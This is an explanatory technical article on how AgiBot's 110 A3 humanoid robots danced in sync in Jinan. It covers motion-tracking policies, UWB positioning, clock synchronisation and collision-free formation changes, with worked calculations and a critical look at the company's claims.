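All of this evidence comes from a few trials, often only one or two for each version and always on the same floor. It shows what can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often. Throughout, the robot reliably fell on foam when no one was holding it, because the simulated floor had always been hard.

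Shehata made one G1 dance for longer than the A3s did, using a public video, open-source software and a single consumer graphics card. By late 2026, getting one humanoid robot to dance for six minutes was no longer a major technical achievement, but getting 110 heavier robots to do it together was harder.

### Acrobatics and general-purpose policies

Robots have learned much harder movements than upright dancing in this way. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), whose training method Shehata used, reported a real humanoid performing jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. The version published in *Science Robotics* in August 2026 added spin kicks and aerial cartwheels, all trained with the same settings, whereas earlier methods had often needed separate tuning for each movement.

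A policy trained for one dance can perform only that dance. Many researchers are working on general-purpose policies that can follow any suitable movement without further training, which would let a company change a show much faster. In March 2026, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented OmniXtreme, a single system for dozens of extreme movements, including backflips and Thomas flares, in which a gymnast's legs circle above the floor. It learns in two stages instead of training one policy from scratch, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026).

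More training data has helped. The Chinese company Galbot trained a policy called Humanoid-GPT on two billion frames of motion capture. The policy followed 92.58 percent of movements it had not seen in training, compared with 76.89 percent for a simpler network trained on two million frames, according to 机器之心's *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了，还有史上最大动捕数据，整整20亿帧* (2026).

Training also takes much less computing than it used to. SONIC, a general-purpose policy from the chipmaker Nvidia, took seven days to train on 128 graphics processors. *SuperMimic*, a project from 2026, scored higher on the same 129,514 movements after three hours on one processor. It trained the policy inside a learned model of the physics, which makes it possible to calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the result. After almost ten hours of training on two processors, it failed on none of the movements,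 while SONIC failed on 179, about one in 700. SuperMimic's policy also ran on a real G1.

A low average failure rate can hide trouble with the hardest movements. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) tested SONIC and two other general-purpose policies, TWIST and GMT, on seven difficult movements in simulation, with six attempts at each. The movements included a backflip, a side flip and a long Tai Chi routine. SONIC had some success with the steadier ones, but all three policies struggled with fast changes of pose and time in the air. The researchers' own system, which repairs the recorded movements before training, succeeded on all seven. Because the researchers chose the movements, the test is better evidence of the older policies' limits than of their own system's superiority.

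The type of floor also matters. Lu (2026) notes in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* that general-purpose policies usually train only on flat ground. A new policy called InterTrack, which takes the surroundings into account, succeeded in 81.3 percent of tests on uneven terrain, compared with about 19 percent for the best older policy tested. A convention centre is therefore an easier place for robots to dance than a park or a street.

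Similar general-purpose policies can perform differently depending on the details of their training. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) changed common design choices and tested the resulting policies on the same set of human movements. Some choices clearly affected how closely the robot followed the movement, while others mainly changed how hard the motors worked or how complicated the training was. It would therefore be hard to judge AgiBot's policies by their general type, even if the company disclosed it.

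### AgiBot's own motion models

In April 2026, at the event where it presented the A3, AgiBot (2026) announced two models for movement. The Behavioral Foundation Model (BFM) is supposed to let a robot imitate a human movement, such as a dance, immediately after one demonstration or a short video. The Generative Control Foundation Model (GCFM) is supposed to turn text, sound or video into movement in real time, so that a robot could improvise a dance to music.

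AgiBot's announcement gives no success rates, tracking errors or test conditions for either model, and the company does not appear to have published any since. By contrast, AgiBot's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* claims that GO-2, the company's model for handling objects, achieved record scores on several robotics benchmarks.

Two published models have names similar to AgiBot's BFM, so it is easy to credit their results to AgiBot by mistake. Neither has a known link to AgiBot's model. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a model trained on large collections of movement. *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, from the CMU Robotics Institute, describes BFM-Zero, which Carnegie Mellon University and Meta developed.

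After its X2 and A2 robots performed at a trade fair in Shanghai in November 2025, AgiBot said it had kept joint motion error to the millimetre level, the only accuracy figure it has given for its dancing robots. Joints rotate, so their errors are normally measured in degrees, and AgiBot did not explain what it had measured or how. Millimetre accuracy in the positions of hands and feet would be remarkable, since the score of 0.96 for body positions in Shehata's simulations corresponds to a typical error of about 6 centimetres. AgiBot may have meant how precisely a motor can return to the same angle, which is a much weaker measure of how accurately a robot dances.

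AgiBot also has LinkCraft, a tool for creating robot movements without writing code, which it presents as one of its three main development platforms. LinkCraft would suit the shared library of movements that Wang described in Jinan. Choreographers could have assembled the routine from movements the A3 had already learned, without training a new policy for the whole dance. But AgiBot has not said whether it used LinkCraft, BFM or GCFM for the performance.

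Whatever method it used, AgiBot would not have had to train the robots one by one, because a policy is a file that can easily be copied to all 110 robots if they are similar enough. *MimicAll* (2026) suggests that a policy can also work across different designs when it receives a description of the robot's body. In its tests, one policy followed movements for 30 seconds in 98.3 percent of attempts on simulated bodies like those it had trained on, and in 93.5 percent on bodies outside that range.

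Robots of the same model still need careful calibration. Wang's claim about identical joint zero positions matters because the variations in Shehata's training covered errors of only about one degree. Shehata suspected that hand-adjusted joint zeros made one G1 keep drifting as it walked.

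## How each robot knows where it is on the floor

A badly set joint zero can make a robot veer slightly, which does little harm when the robot dances alone but can cause a collision among 110 robots. The A3 relies on UWB radio to find its place on the floor, because the sensors that keep it upright do not measure that.

### Why a walking robot drifts

Without an outside reference, a robot has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements from a known starting point. Sensors measure the joint angles of the leg on the ground, and the onboard computer uses them to calculate where the trunk is relative to that foot. As long as the foot stays still, any change in this relative position means the trunk has moved. When the other foot lands, it becomes the new reference point.

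Each step adds a small error to the robot's estimate of its position, because the foot slides, the sole compresses or a joint sensor is off. Random errors partly cancel out. If each of 400 steps has a typical random error of 1 centimetre, the total is about 20 centimetres (1 centimetre times the square root of 400). If the error is always in the same direction, even 1 millimetre per step adds up to 40 centimetres.

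Errors in the robot's heading, the direction it faces, matter more over longer distances. A robot that is one degree off ends up 17 centimetres to the side after walking 10 metres.

The inertial sensor is even less useful for measuring position over more than a few seconds. It measures acceleration, which the computer has to add up twice to get a distance, so a constant acceleration error a produces a distance error of ½ · a · t² after time t. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 50 centimetres after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

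At the rate Shehata's G1 drifted, a robot would drift almost 90 centimetres over the Jinan routine. Reports of the event do not give the spacing between the robots. If their centres were 1.5 metres apart, two A3s standing side by side, each 52 centimetres wide, would have 98 centimetres between their bodies, and much less with their arms out. They would collide if each drifted 49 centimetres towards the other.

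Each robot has its own calibration errors and slips at different moments, so the robots would mostly drift closer together or farther apart. Their spacing would stay the same if they all drifted the same way. Smaller errors would also spoil the countdown digits, which depend on the robots' positions relative to each other.

### How UWB measures distance

A UWB positioning system has radios called anchors at known fixed points and a radio called a tag on each moving object. *超宽带（UWB）助力打造未来智能工厂*, a white paper from the American UWB chip maker Qorvo, describes the same arrangement for tracking tools, goods and vehicles in factories.

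A radio pulse travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so to measure distance to one centimetre, the system must time the pulse to about 0.03 nanoseconds. UWB makes this possible by spreading its signal over a wide band of frequencies, usually about 500 megahertz, which allows pulses only about 2 nanoseconds long. The receiver times the front edge of the pulse, and a shorter pulse has a sharper edge, which can be timed more precisely.

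The simplest method is two-way ranging. The tag sends a message, and the anchor waits for a short reply time and answers. The distance d is

d = c · (T_round − T_reply) / 2

where c is the speed of light, T_round is the time between the tag's message and the arrival of the answer, and T_reply is the anchor's waiting time.

The weakness of this method is that the tag measures T_round with its own clock and the anchor measures T_reply with another. If the clocks run at rates that differ by a fraction e, the distance is wrong by about

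c · e · T_reply / 2

If the reply time is 1 millisecond and the clocks differ by 20 parts per million, which is realistic for inexpensive quartz crystals, the timing error is 10 nanoseconds. The measured distance is then wrong by 3 metres, which is too inaccurate to be useful for dancing robots.

Double-sided ranging removes almost all of this error with a third message. The tag answers the anchor's answer, so that each device measures one round trip and one reply time. The travel time T is then

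T = (R₁ · R₂ − D₁ · D₂) / (R₁ + R₂ + D₁ + D₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two round-trip times and D₁ and D₂ are the two reply times. The clock error now affects only the travel time, which is tiny, and no longer the much longer reply times. With clocks that are each accurate to 20 parts per million, a distance of 10 metres is wrong by at most 0.2 millimetres from this cause.

The other common method, time difference of arrival, does not need a conversation between the tag and each anchor. The tag sends one message, and the anchors compare when they received it. For anchors 1 and 2,

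d₂ − d₁ = c · (t₂ − t₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the tag and t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times. Each such difference places the tag somewhere on a curve, a hyperbola, and the curves from several pairs of anchors cross at the tag's position.

Engineers call this the uplink version. In the downlink version, the anchors transmit and each tag calculates its own position from the signals it receives. *DIY UWB Precise Positioning with Downlink TDOA*, a guide on Qorvo's engineering forum, covers a complete downlink system.

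Time difference of arrival needs anchors with closely matched clocks. Two clocks that differ by 20 parts per million drift a nanosecond apart every 50 microseconds, and each nanosecond adds 30 centimetres of error. The system therefore has to measure and correct the difference constantly. The dance itself needs much less precise timing, because the audience can't see nanosecond differences between robots.

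### From distances to a position

Suppose three anchors stand at the corners of a floor, at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20) metres, and a robot stands at (6, 8). Ignoring height, its distances from the anchors are:

- d₁ = √(6² + 8²) = 10.00 m
- d₂ = √(14² + 8²) = 16.12 m
- d₃ = √(6² + 12²) = 13.42 m

Each distance puts the robot on a circle around one anchor. Subtracting the equations of the circles from one another removes the squares of x and y, which leaves

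x = (400 + d₁² − d₂²) / 40 = (400 + 100 − 260) / 40 = 6

y = (400 + d₁² − d₃²) / 40 = (400 + 100 − 180) / 40 = 8

If the second distance is measured 30 centimetres too long, d₂ becomes 16.42 metres, its square rises to about 269.8, and x falls to 5.76. The computed position shifts by about 24 centimetres, although the robot has not moved and the other two distances are correct.

The false position is 9.86 metres from the first anchor, but the measured distance was 10.00 metres. A computer can use such disagreements to detect a fault, but with only three anchors it cannot determine which distance is wrong. A system for a crowded floor therefore needs spare anchors, so that it can drop a bad measurement and still calculate a position.

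### Blocked and reflected signals

Reflected radio signals can easily cause an error of 30 centimetres among 110 robots. AgiBot builds the A3 partly from magnesium and titanium alloys, which reflect radio waves. The human body absorbs them because it is mostly water. If a robot or a spectator blocks the direct path, the receiver may miss the weakened direct pulse and time a later reflection instead. In the example above, the pulse between the robot and the second anchor would travel 30 centimetres further if it bounced off another robot about 1.6 metres to the side of the halfway point.

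Even when the direct path is clear, reflections can distort the edge of the direct pulse. A 2-nanosecond pulse is about 60 centimetres long in air, so it overlaps with any reflection whose path is less than about 60 centimetres longer.

Averaging repeated measurements does not solve this problem, because blocked signals almost always make the measured distance too long. A reflected path is always longer than the direct one, and a robot that stands still behind a neighbour could get the same wrong result repeatedly.

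The best remedy is to mount the anchors high enough for the signals to pass over the robots' heads. How high depends on where the tag is, which AgiBot has not disclosed. Suppose a neighbouring robot 1.73 metres tall stands 1.5 metres from the tag, directly between it and an anchor 10 metres away. If the tag is in the chest, 1.2 metres above the floor, the anchor must be at least 4.7 metres high for the signal to clear the neighbour's head. If the tag is in the head, at 1.6 metres, 2.5 metres is enough. Raised arms would still block the signal from time to time.

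### How many robots can share the radio channel

Two tags that transmit at once on the same channel can spoil each other's measurements, so the system has to give them turns. The number of turns depends on the ranging method. The table is for four anchors, 110 robots and 0.25 milliseconds per message, including the gap after it, which allows 4,000 messages per second.

| Method | Messages to locate all 110 robots once | Position updates per robot per second |
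|---|---|---|
| Double-sided ranging, one anchor at a time | 1,320 | 3 |
| Double-sided ranging, with messages shared among anchors | 660 | 6 |
| Time difference of arrival, uplink | 110 | 36 |
| Time difference of arrival, downlink | 4 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, because a real system loses some messages and uses others to synchronize its clocks. The differences between the methods are still large. With three updates per second, a robot walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres between updates. The downlink method suits big groups best because adding robots adds no radio traffic.

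AgiBot has not said which method the A3 uses. It advertises coordination of more than 100 robots, which any of the four methods could support if the robots can track their positions between updates with their own sensors.

### Heading, and combining the sensors

A single UWB tag gives the position of one point on the robot, but not which way the robot faces. Adding a second tag would give only a rough heading. If the two tags were 40 centimetres apart, about the width of the shoulders, and each position had a typical error of 10 centimetres, the heading would be off by about 20 degrees.

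A robot can also work out its heading by comparing its positions before and after a short walk. Over one metre, the same position errors would produce a heading error of about eight degrees, and the method does not work for a robot dancing on the spot. A magnetic compass can also give the heading, but motors and steel beams disturb it.

The usual solution is a gyroscope, the part of the inertial sensor that measures rotation. It is accurate over short periods but drifts. If it drifted by one degree per minute, the heading would be almost six degrees off by the end of the Jinan routine, and a robot that then walked 3 metres would arrive about 30 centimetres to one side. UWB positions collected while the robot walks can correct this drift.

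Engineers commonly combine the sensors with a Kalman filter, a calculation that weights each source of information by its expected error. It first predicts the robot's new position from the onboard sensors, then corrects the prediction with the UWB measurement. In one dimension the correction is

K = P / (P + R)

x_new = x + K · (z − x)

where x is the predicted position, z is the UWB measurement, P and R are the squares of their typical errors, and K is the share of the difference that the filter applies.

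Suppose the onboard sensors put the robot at 6.00 metres with a typical error of 5 centimetres, and UWB puts it at 6.12 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres. Then K = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 6.024 metres. Its typical error is about 4.5 centimetres, smaller than either source's. The onboard sensors keep the estimate current between UWB updates, and the updates stop the sensors' errors from growing without limit.

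The filter also reduces the effect of a blocked signal. If the false position from the earlier example arrives once, the estimate moves by only about 5 centimetres instead of 24. But if the same error arrives ten times in a row and K stays at 0.2, the estimate ends up about 22 centimetres off.

Many systems discard measurements that differ too much from the prediction, often by more than three times the expected difference. Here the expected difference is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 centimetres, so an error of 24 centimetres is only about twice as large and would not be discarded. A stricter limit would catch it but also discard more good measurements.

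A wrong position estimate can make a robot move when it should stay in place, as happened with Shehata's second version. A dancing robot should therefore correct its position gradually, or wait for a part of the routine in which it walks anyway.

### How accurate UWB is compared with other methods

Published accuracy figures for UWB mostly describe typical or favourable conditions. *HarmonyOS APP开发* (Jack20, 2026), a developer's guide to positioning on Huawei's operating system, gives a figure of 0.1 to 0.3 metres, described as centimetre-level accuracy. It lists 0.1 to 0.2 metres as the accuracy needed for indoor robot navigation, so ordinary UWB is only just good enough.

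AgiBot's product page for the A3 lists a "single-unit accuracy" of better than ±10 centimetres, which is at the better end of this range. The reseller RBTX gives the same figure, but neither company says whether it is a maximum or a typical error, or how many robots and people were nearby during the test. The examples above suggest that obstruction could easily add 20 or 30 centimetres to the error.

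The alternatives are either too coarse or not fitted to this robot. The Wi-Fi and Bluetooth figures below come from Jack20, and the figure for ordinary satellite positioning comes from Qorvo. The figures for lidar and corrected satellite positioning are typical values for good conditions.

| Method | Accuracy | Available on the A3 | Main problem in a dense formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi signal patterns | 3 to 10 m | Wi-Fi for communication | Too coarse |
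| Bluetooth beacons | 1 to 5 m | Bluetooth for communication | Too coarse |
| Ordinary satellite positioning | within 10 m | Yes | Too coarse, and roofs block it |
| Satellite positioning with RTK | 1 to 2 cm | No | Needs open sky |
| Lidar | a few centimetres | No | Neighbours hide the surroundings |
| UWB | 10 to 30 cm | Yes | Blocked and reflected signals |

Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning corrects satellite signals with measurements from a receiver at a known point nearby. It is well suited to an open square but not to an exhibition hall.

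Lidar measures distances with laser light, and a robot can find its position by comparing these distances with a map. At a spacing of 1.5 metres, the eight nearest A3s would hide about a third of a robot's horizon and the rows behind them would hide much of the rest, though scanning the ceiling would help. Lidar needs no anchors, so it is more practical than UWB for a robot that has to work throughout a large building.

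According to the A3's user manual, which AGIBOT (2026) released in May, the robot has no RTK, lidar or depth cameras, and the cameras in its head are for interacting with people. AgiBot could have written software that also uses them for navigation, but its account of Jinan doesn't mention this. UWB was therefore probably the robots' only precise outside reference.

The A3 Ultra has much more navigation equipment, including lidar, depth cameras and RTK satellite positioning, according to AGIBOT's *Expedition A3 Ultra Overview*. Its store page advertises accuracy better than ±1 centimetre, depending on the configuration, task and operating conditions, but that figure does not apply to the robots in Jinan.

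### AgiBot's positioning claims

AgiBot describes the positioning accuracy of both robots as "centimetre-level", although the figure for one is ten times the figure for the other. For the A3, the phrase can only mean an error of several centimetres, up to about ten. Global Times and Wiedza o Chinach did not report the more modest figure given on the product page.

An accuracy of ±10 centimetres would have been enough for the dance. At a spacing of 1.5 metres, two neighbours that were each 10 centimetres too close to the other would still be 1.3 metres apart, which leaves a reasonable gap. A successful performance is therefore consistent with AgiBot's specification, but it cannot show that the system was more accurate than that, because spectators would hardly notice whether a robot stood 2 or 10 centimetres from its mark.

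AgiBot went further in the text that 浦东观察 published, saying that the 110 robots kept their precise positions despite sunlight, crowds and robots that blocked one another's signals, and that their coordinates did not drift. If true, some of these claims would prove much more than others.

Resistance to sunlight is normal for a UWB system, because sunlight does not interfere with its radio pulses. Sunlight can dazzle cameras and disturb lidar and infrared depth cameras, so the claim describes an advantage of UWB over optical methods. UWB also normally does not drift. It measures each position afresh from the anchors, so errors do not build up as they do when a robot counts its own steps. UWB errors are typically sudden jumps or a constant offset behind an obstacle.

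Resistance to blocked signals would be more impressive, especially in the middle of the group. The performance is some evidence of it, since repeated errors of half a metre would probably have caused visible collisions or broken digits, and the press reported none. But AgiBot has not disclosed the number, height or position of the anchors, so it is unclear how hard this test was. If AgiBot mounted them high above the floor, a crowd around the edge would have blocked very little.

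The venue may also have been easier than the description suggests, because the robots probably danced indoors. The trade site RFID世界网 (2026) wrote in *智元110台机器人齐舞破纪录* that the robots succeeded under ideal venue conditions, and that this did not show they could cope outdoors or on production lines. AgiBot also said the ability could be copied directly to outdoor parades in theme parks and shows in public squares, which would be an odd promise if the robots had just danced outdoors.

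Using the same system outdoors would require more setup. 于 and colleagues reported that the A3 leaves the factory with its UWB module installed and needs no extra hardware for group performances, but someone still has to install anchors at the venue and measure their positions. For a fixed stage, this is a modest job that staff do once. A parade route several hundred metres long would need many more anchors, and the A3 has no RTK to replace them.

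AgiBot had advertised UWB positioning for 100-robot performances in its April announcement. Jinan was a good opportunity to publish measurements of its accuracy, but the company released none. A simple and convincing test would be to film the floor from above, compare each robot's position with its planned one, and report the typical and largest errors for robots at the edge and in the middle.

Customers may find it hard to run such a test themselves. AgiBot's *V3.1 Documentation and Interface Change Log* (2026) lists new ways for outside developers to read the A3's inertial sensor and cameras, but none for UWB. The log covers changes only up to July, and AgiBot warns that the documentation is incomplete, so it may have added one since. Even without one, a customer could measure the robots' actual positions with an overhead camera.

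## How 110 robots keep time and change formation

UWB radio can give a robot its current position. To dance in a group, each robot also needs a target position for each moment of the music, and all 110 need shared timing. AgiBot says LinkBots, its group-control software, provides both.

### What AgiBot has disclosed about LinkBots

In the text that 浦东观察 published, AgiBot claimed that LinkBots and UWB together give the A3 a common time base, common trajectory planning and synchronisation to the millisecond. A common time base means that all the robots use the same clock. Common trajectory planning presumably means that one program plans every robot's path so that they don't get in each other's way. AgiBot said this would also allow parades of 100 robots and shows in which separate groups perform their own acts.

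于 and colleagues reported that a dual-module 5G system gave the robots a highly reliable link. This could mean that each robot has two radios, with one ready to take over from the other. The modules may instead be alternatives for different markets, since AgiBot's product page for the A3 lists one type of 5G module for China and another for overseas. The A3 also has Wi-Fi, but it is unclear whether the robots used that as well in Jinan.

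AgiBot has published almost nothing about how LinkBots works. In August 2026, AgiBot's *Document Center* offered a user manual, a quick start guide, a service guide and tutorial videos for the A3, including dances called "Baby Shark" and "Punk Party", but no document on LinkBots. The manual covers one robot at a time. An operator picks a dance from a list in an app, slides a control to start it and confirms a safety prompt, which would be an impractical way to start 110 robots together.

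On its store page for the A3 Ultra, AgiBot credits LinkBots with "hundred-unit coordination" but does not explain how it works. On the page for the ordinary A3, the company gives the limit for group control as "100+" robots in one place and "up to 100" in another. The Jinan dance, with 110 robots, exceeded the lower figure.

AgiBot's earlier tools give some idea of what LinkBots may do. AgiBot advertises that users can plan group shows for the A2 Lite, an older full-size robot, by setting each movement, its duration and the walking speed, and arranging the movements in sequences. When AgiBot (2025) launched LinkCraft, it said users could send several robots their own movements, voices and expressions with one click. At that point LinkCraft worked only with the small X2. With both tools, people prepare the sequences beforehand.

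AgiBot has not disclosed where the robots get their common time, which computer plans their paths or what measurement its "millisecond" figure is based on. Standard methods exist for timing and path planning, and LinkBots probably uses similar ones.

### Live commands or a stored routine

A central computer can send robots commands throughout a performance, or each robot can store its part in advance and start at an agreed time.

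*Formation Control*, a guide from the Chinese company DJI for its RoboMaster educational robots, contains a simple example of live commands. Two wheeled robots join the same Wi-Fi network as a computer, and a script on the computer sends them text commands.

This is much harder with 110 humanoids. If the computer sent each robot new joint targets 50 times a second, it would send 5,500 messages a second. If each message occupied the Wi-Fi channel for 0.2 milliseconds, including the gap after it, the messages would need 1.1 seconds of airtime every second. Spreading the robots over several channels would solve that, but a message that arrived 50 milliseconds late would still leave a robot without new targets for two or three control cycles, perhaps in the middle of a jump.

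A live system would therefore do better to leave balance to the policy on each robot and send only short commands, such as "start the next movement" or "walk to this point". A delay would then make a robot late but wouldn't make it fall. Delays vary, though, so if one robot receives the command after 5 milliseconds and its neighbour after 80, they start 75 milliseconds apart.

A better network reduces this problem. *5G Advanced Facilitates Multi Robot Collaboration* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade association GSMA, warns that Wi-Fi can suffer from interference and congestion, and presents a private 5G network as the alternative. AgiBot helped develop this network with China Telecom, ZTE and the robot company DroidUp. ZTE, which sells the equipment, claims the network lets several robots sense, plan and act together in under 10 milliseconds. Nobody has reported that AgiBot used such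 a network in Jinan.

If the robots store the routine in advance, most network delays don't matter. A recording of the whole Jinan routine, with 31 joint angles and the robot's position and orientation 50 times a second, would take up about 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. The operator would copy each part to the robots beforehand, wait for every robot to confirm that it was ready, and send a start time several seconds ahead. That message could take 5 milliseconds or 500, as long as it arrived before the start.

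Boston Dynamics' *Choreographer Developer Guide* describes a tool for preparing dances in this way for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. A user arranges moves on a timeline, adjusts them to the song's tempo and previews the dance on a screen. Spot's software also accepts a start time on the robot's own clock, which lets several robots begin together.

During the dance, each robot can use the shared time to find its place in the recording:

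k = f · (t − t₀)

where t₀ is the start time, t is the current time, f is the number of frames per second and k is the number of the frame the robot should be following. If the robot's computer misses a cycle, the robot skips a frame and is back in time. If it counted frames instead, every missed cycle would put it further behind. At 50 frames per second, missing one cycle in a thousand would make a robot about a third of a second late by the end of the Jinan routine.

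The wave in Jinan would have needed only a small change to this formula. All the robots can store the same movement, with a later start time for each successive row. If each row starts 0.2 seconds after the one in front, a wave crosses eleven rows in two seconds.

AgiBot most likely used stored routines in Jinan. Its robots already play dances from a list, its authoring tool sends finished actions to them, and a common time base is most useful when robots must act together without waiting for a command. This is an inference, and AgiBot may also have combined stored routines with a live link. A live link would let the operator stop the show or correct a robot that was out of position, which is one of the uses GSMA describes for 5G.

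The main disadvantage of a stored routine is that it cannot follow a live band that slows down, but this does not matter with recorded music.

### Keeping the clocks together

Before robots can start at an agreed time, their clocks have to agree. The usual method is an exchange of messages, as in the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over the internet. The robot notes the time t₁ when it sends a request. The time server notes t₂ when the request arrives and t₃ when it answers, and the robot notes t₄ when the answer arrives. The difference between the clocks, called the offset, is

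θ = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

and the time the messages spent on the network is

δ = (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)

Suppose the times are t₁ = 1,000, t₂ = 1,045, t₃ = 1,046 and t₄ = 1,011 milliseconds. The offset is (45 + 35) / 2 = 40 milliseconds, so the robot has to move its clock forward by 40 milliseconds. The messages spent 11 − 1 = 10 milliseconds on the network.

The formula assumes that the messages take equally long in both directions. If the request had taken 9 milliseconds and the answer only 1, the formula would have given an offset of 44 milliseconds, which is 4 milliseconds too high. The error is at most half of δ, so robots on a busy Wi-Fi network can repeat the exchange many times and use the results with the shortest network time.

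Once set, the clocks drift apart slowly. If two clocks run at rates that differ by 20 parts per million, after five minutes they are

300 s × 0.00002 = 0.006 s

or 6 milliseconds apart. Over the Jinan routine, the difference would reach about 7 milliseconds. After a day without correction it would be 1.7 seconds, so the robots should set their clocks shortly before the show. They can also correct them during it, in steps too small to make a robot jerk.

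The A3 could also get the time from satellite signals, if they could get through the roof, or from its UWB system. Whichever source AgiBot used, millisecond agreement between clocks is plausible and unremarkable.

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if each robot waited to hear the first beat, a robot 30 metres from the loudspeakers would start about 87 milliseconds after one beside them. That delay is more than ten times the clock difference at the end of the routine. With a shared clock, all the robots start together however far they are from the loudspeakers.

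A spectator 30 metres from the loudspeakers sees the robots move almost instantly but hears the beat 87 milliseconds later. This delay would probably not bother anyone. According to the International Telecommunication Union's guidance for television, viewers start to notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. The organisers can also place more loudspeakers around the floor or start the dance slightly after the music, though no single adjustment can suit every seat.

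### Why synchronised commands do not guarantee synchronised limbs

A delay of a few milliseconds is also hard to see. If two robots swing their hands at 2 metres per second and one is 6 milliseconds late, its hand is 1.2 centimetres behind. At 50 milliseconds the gap is 10 centimetres, which is much easier to notice in a straight row.

Even if the robots' clocks agree perfectly, their hands may not move together. A policy that runs 50 times a second issues a new command every 20 milliseconds. Unless the software also aligns these cycles, one robot may start a movement almost 20 milliseconds after its neighbour, which puts its hand up to 4 centimetres behind.

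The joints also add a delay. In the motor formula that Shehata's G1 and many other robots use, a lightly loaded joint turning at a steady speed trails its target by about k_d / kₚ, its damping divided by its stiffness. With a damping of 4 and a stiffness of 150, the delay is 27 milliseconds. If the delay is the same in every robot, they stay in sync, and the policy can learn to set its targets slightly ahead. But if friction made the effective damping 20 percent higher in one robot, its joint would be another 5 milliseconds late. Temperature, wear and battery charge can all create such differences.

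When a foot lands badly, a good control policy changes the next step to keep the robot upright, even if that puts it behind the beat. An error in a joint's zero position can also look like poor timing, because an arm that is always a few degrees too low seems late whenever the robots raise their arms.

"Millisecond synchronisation" could therefore refer to the clocks, the arrival of commands or the movement of the limbs. The claim is ordinary if AgiBot meant the clocks, but extraordinary if it meant that 110 full-size robots moved their limbs within a few milliseconds of one another. AgiBot would need measurements to support the stronger claim. Even a phone filming at 240 frames per second could give a rough check, because the frames are about 4 milliseconds apart.

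### Deciding which robot goes where

A formation is a set of places on the floor. When 110 robots have to change from a block into a digit, the software needs to decide which robot takes which of the 110 new places. This is called the assignment problem. If the robots are interchangeable, there are

110! = 110 × 109 × 108 × … × 1 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷⁸

possible pairings, far more than any computer could check one by one.

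It does not need to check them, because the quantity to minimize for each robot, such as the distance to its new place, does not depend on where the other robots go. The whole problem therefore fits into a table of 110 × 110 = 12,100 values. The Hungarian method, which the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the lowest total. Modern versions add one robot at a time. If the best place for the new robot is already taken, the algorithm looks for the chain of changes that adds the least to the total, in which the new robot takes that place, the robot previously assigned there takes another, and so on until a robot reaches a free place.

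The algorithm performs 110 searches of roughly 110² steps each, for a total of about 1.3 million simple steps. An ordinary laptop can complete these in a fraction of a second. Choreographers can also plan the changes well before the show, when speed hardly matters.

Uniform robots make this easier. If every A3 has the same library of movements, as Wang claimed, any robot can take any place. If only some robots could perform a solo, the software would have to reserve the solo places for them.

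The choice of cost is important. Suppose two robots stand at (0, 0) and (2, 0), measured in metres, and their new places are (2, 2) and (0, 2). They can take these places in two ways:

| Paths | Distance walked by each robot | Sum of squared distances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing: (0, 0) to (2, 2) and (2, 0) to (0, 2) | 2.83 m | 8 + 8 = 16 | Both reach (1, 1) at the same moment and collide |
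| Parallel: (0, 0) to (0, 2) and (2, 0) to (2, 2) | 2 m | 4 + 4 = 8 | They stay 2 m apart |

The safe paths have the lower sum. They also have the lower total distance here, but total distance does not always separate good plans from bad ones. Suppose the same robots have to move to (2, 0) and (4, 0). Both could step 2 metres to the right, or the second could stay where it is while the first walks to (4, 0), straight through the second robot's position. The total distance is 4 metres in both plans, but the sum of squared distances is lower for the safe one, at 4 + 4 = 8 compared with 16 + 0 = 16.

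### A guarantee against collisions

The roboticists Matthew Turpin, Nathan Michael and Vijay Kumar turned this observation into a guarantee in *CAPT* (2014). They considered interchangeable robots of radius R on a floor without obstacles. The robots start together, follow straight lines and arrive together. If the assignment has the lowest possible sum of squared distances, no two robots collide, provided that all the starting places are more than

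2√2 · R ≈ 2.83 R

from one another and all the new places are too.

The reason is fairly simple. Let u be the arrow from one robot to another at the start, and v the arrow between the same two robots at the end. In the best assignment, u and v can never point in broadly opposite directions, because swapping the two robots' destinations would then reduce the sum. Mathematically, their dot product u · v cannot be negative. When the robots have covered a fraction s of their paths, the arrow between them is

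(1 − s) · u + s · v

If both arrows are at least d long, the distance between the robots' centers can't fall below d / √2, which it can reach halfway along the paths. The robots don't collide if d / √2 is greater than 2R, which gives the condition above.

At an assumed spacing of 1.5 metres, the centres of two robots would never come closer than 1.06 metres. Seen from above, an A3 with its arms at its sides fits into a circle with a radius of about 30 centimetres, so the guarantee would require a spacing of about 85 centimetres if the robots walked perfectly. Adding 10 centimetres for positioning errors and 10 for sway and inaccurate steps increases the radius to 50 centimetres and the required spacing to 1.41 metres.

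Robots that walk with their arms stretched out would need much more space. A choreographer can avoid this by having them lower their arms before each formation change. If the places are still too close together, the robots can move one row at a time or follow curved paths, but the simple guarantee for straight lines no longer applies.

### What walking robots add

In the mathematics, a robot is a disc that can slide in any direction at any speed, but a humanoid usually turns towards its destination, walks there and turns back to face the audience. If the longest walk is 6 metres, it takes 5 seconds at 1.2 metres per second. Quarter turns at both ends, at 90 degrees per second, add 2 seconds. The choreographer then has to fill 7 seconds, or 14 beats at 120 beats per minute, with little more than walking. Robots can avoid the turns by stepping sideways or backwards, but they usually walk more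 slowly that way.

The guarantee also requires that, at every moment, all the robots have covered the same fraction of their paths. In the 6-metre example, a robot that has to move only 1 metre should still take 5 seconds, walking at 0.2 metres per second. If it arrives early and waits, it may block another robot's path.

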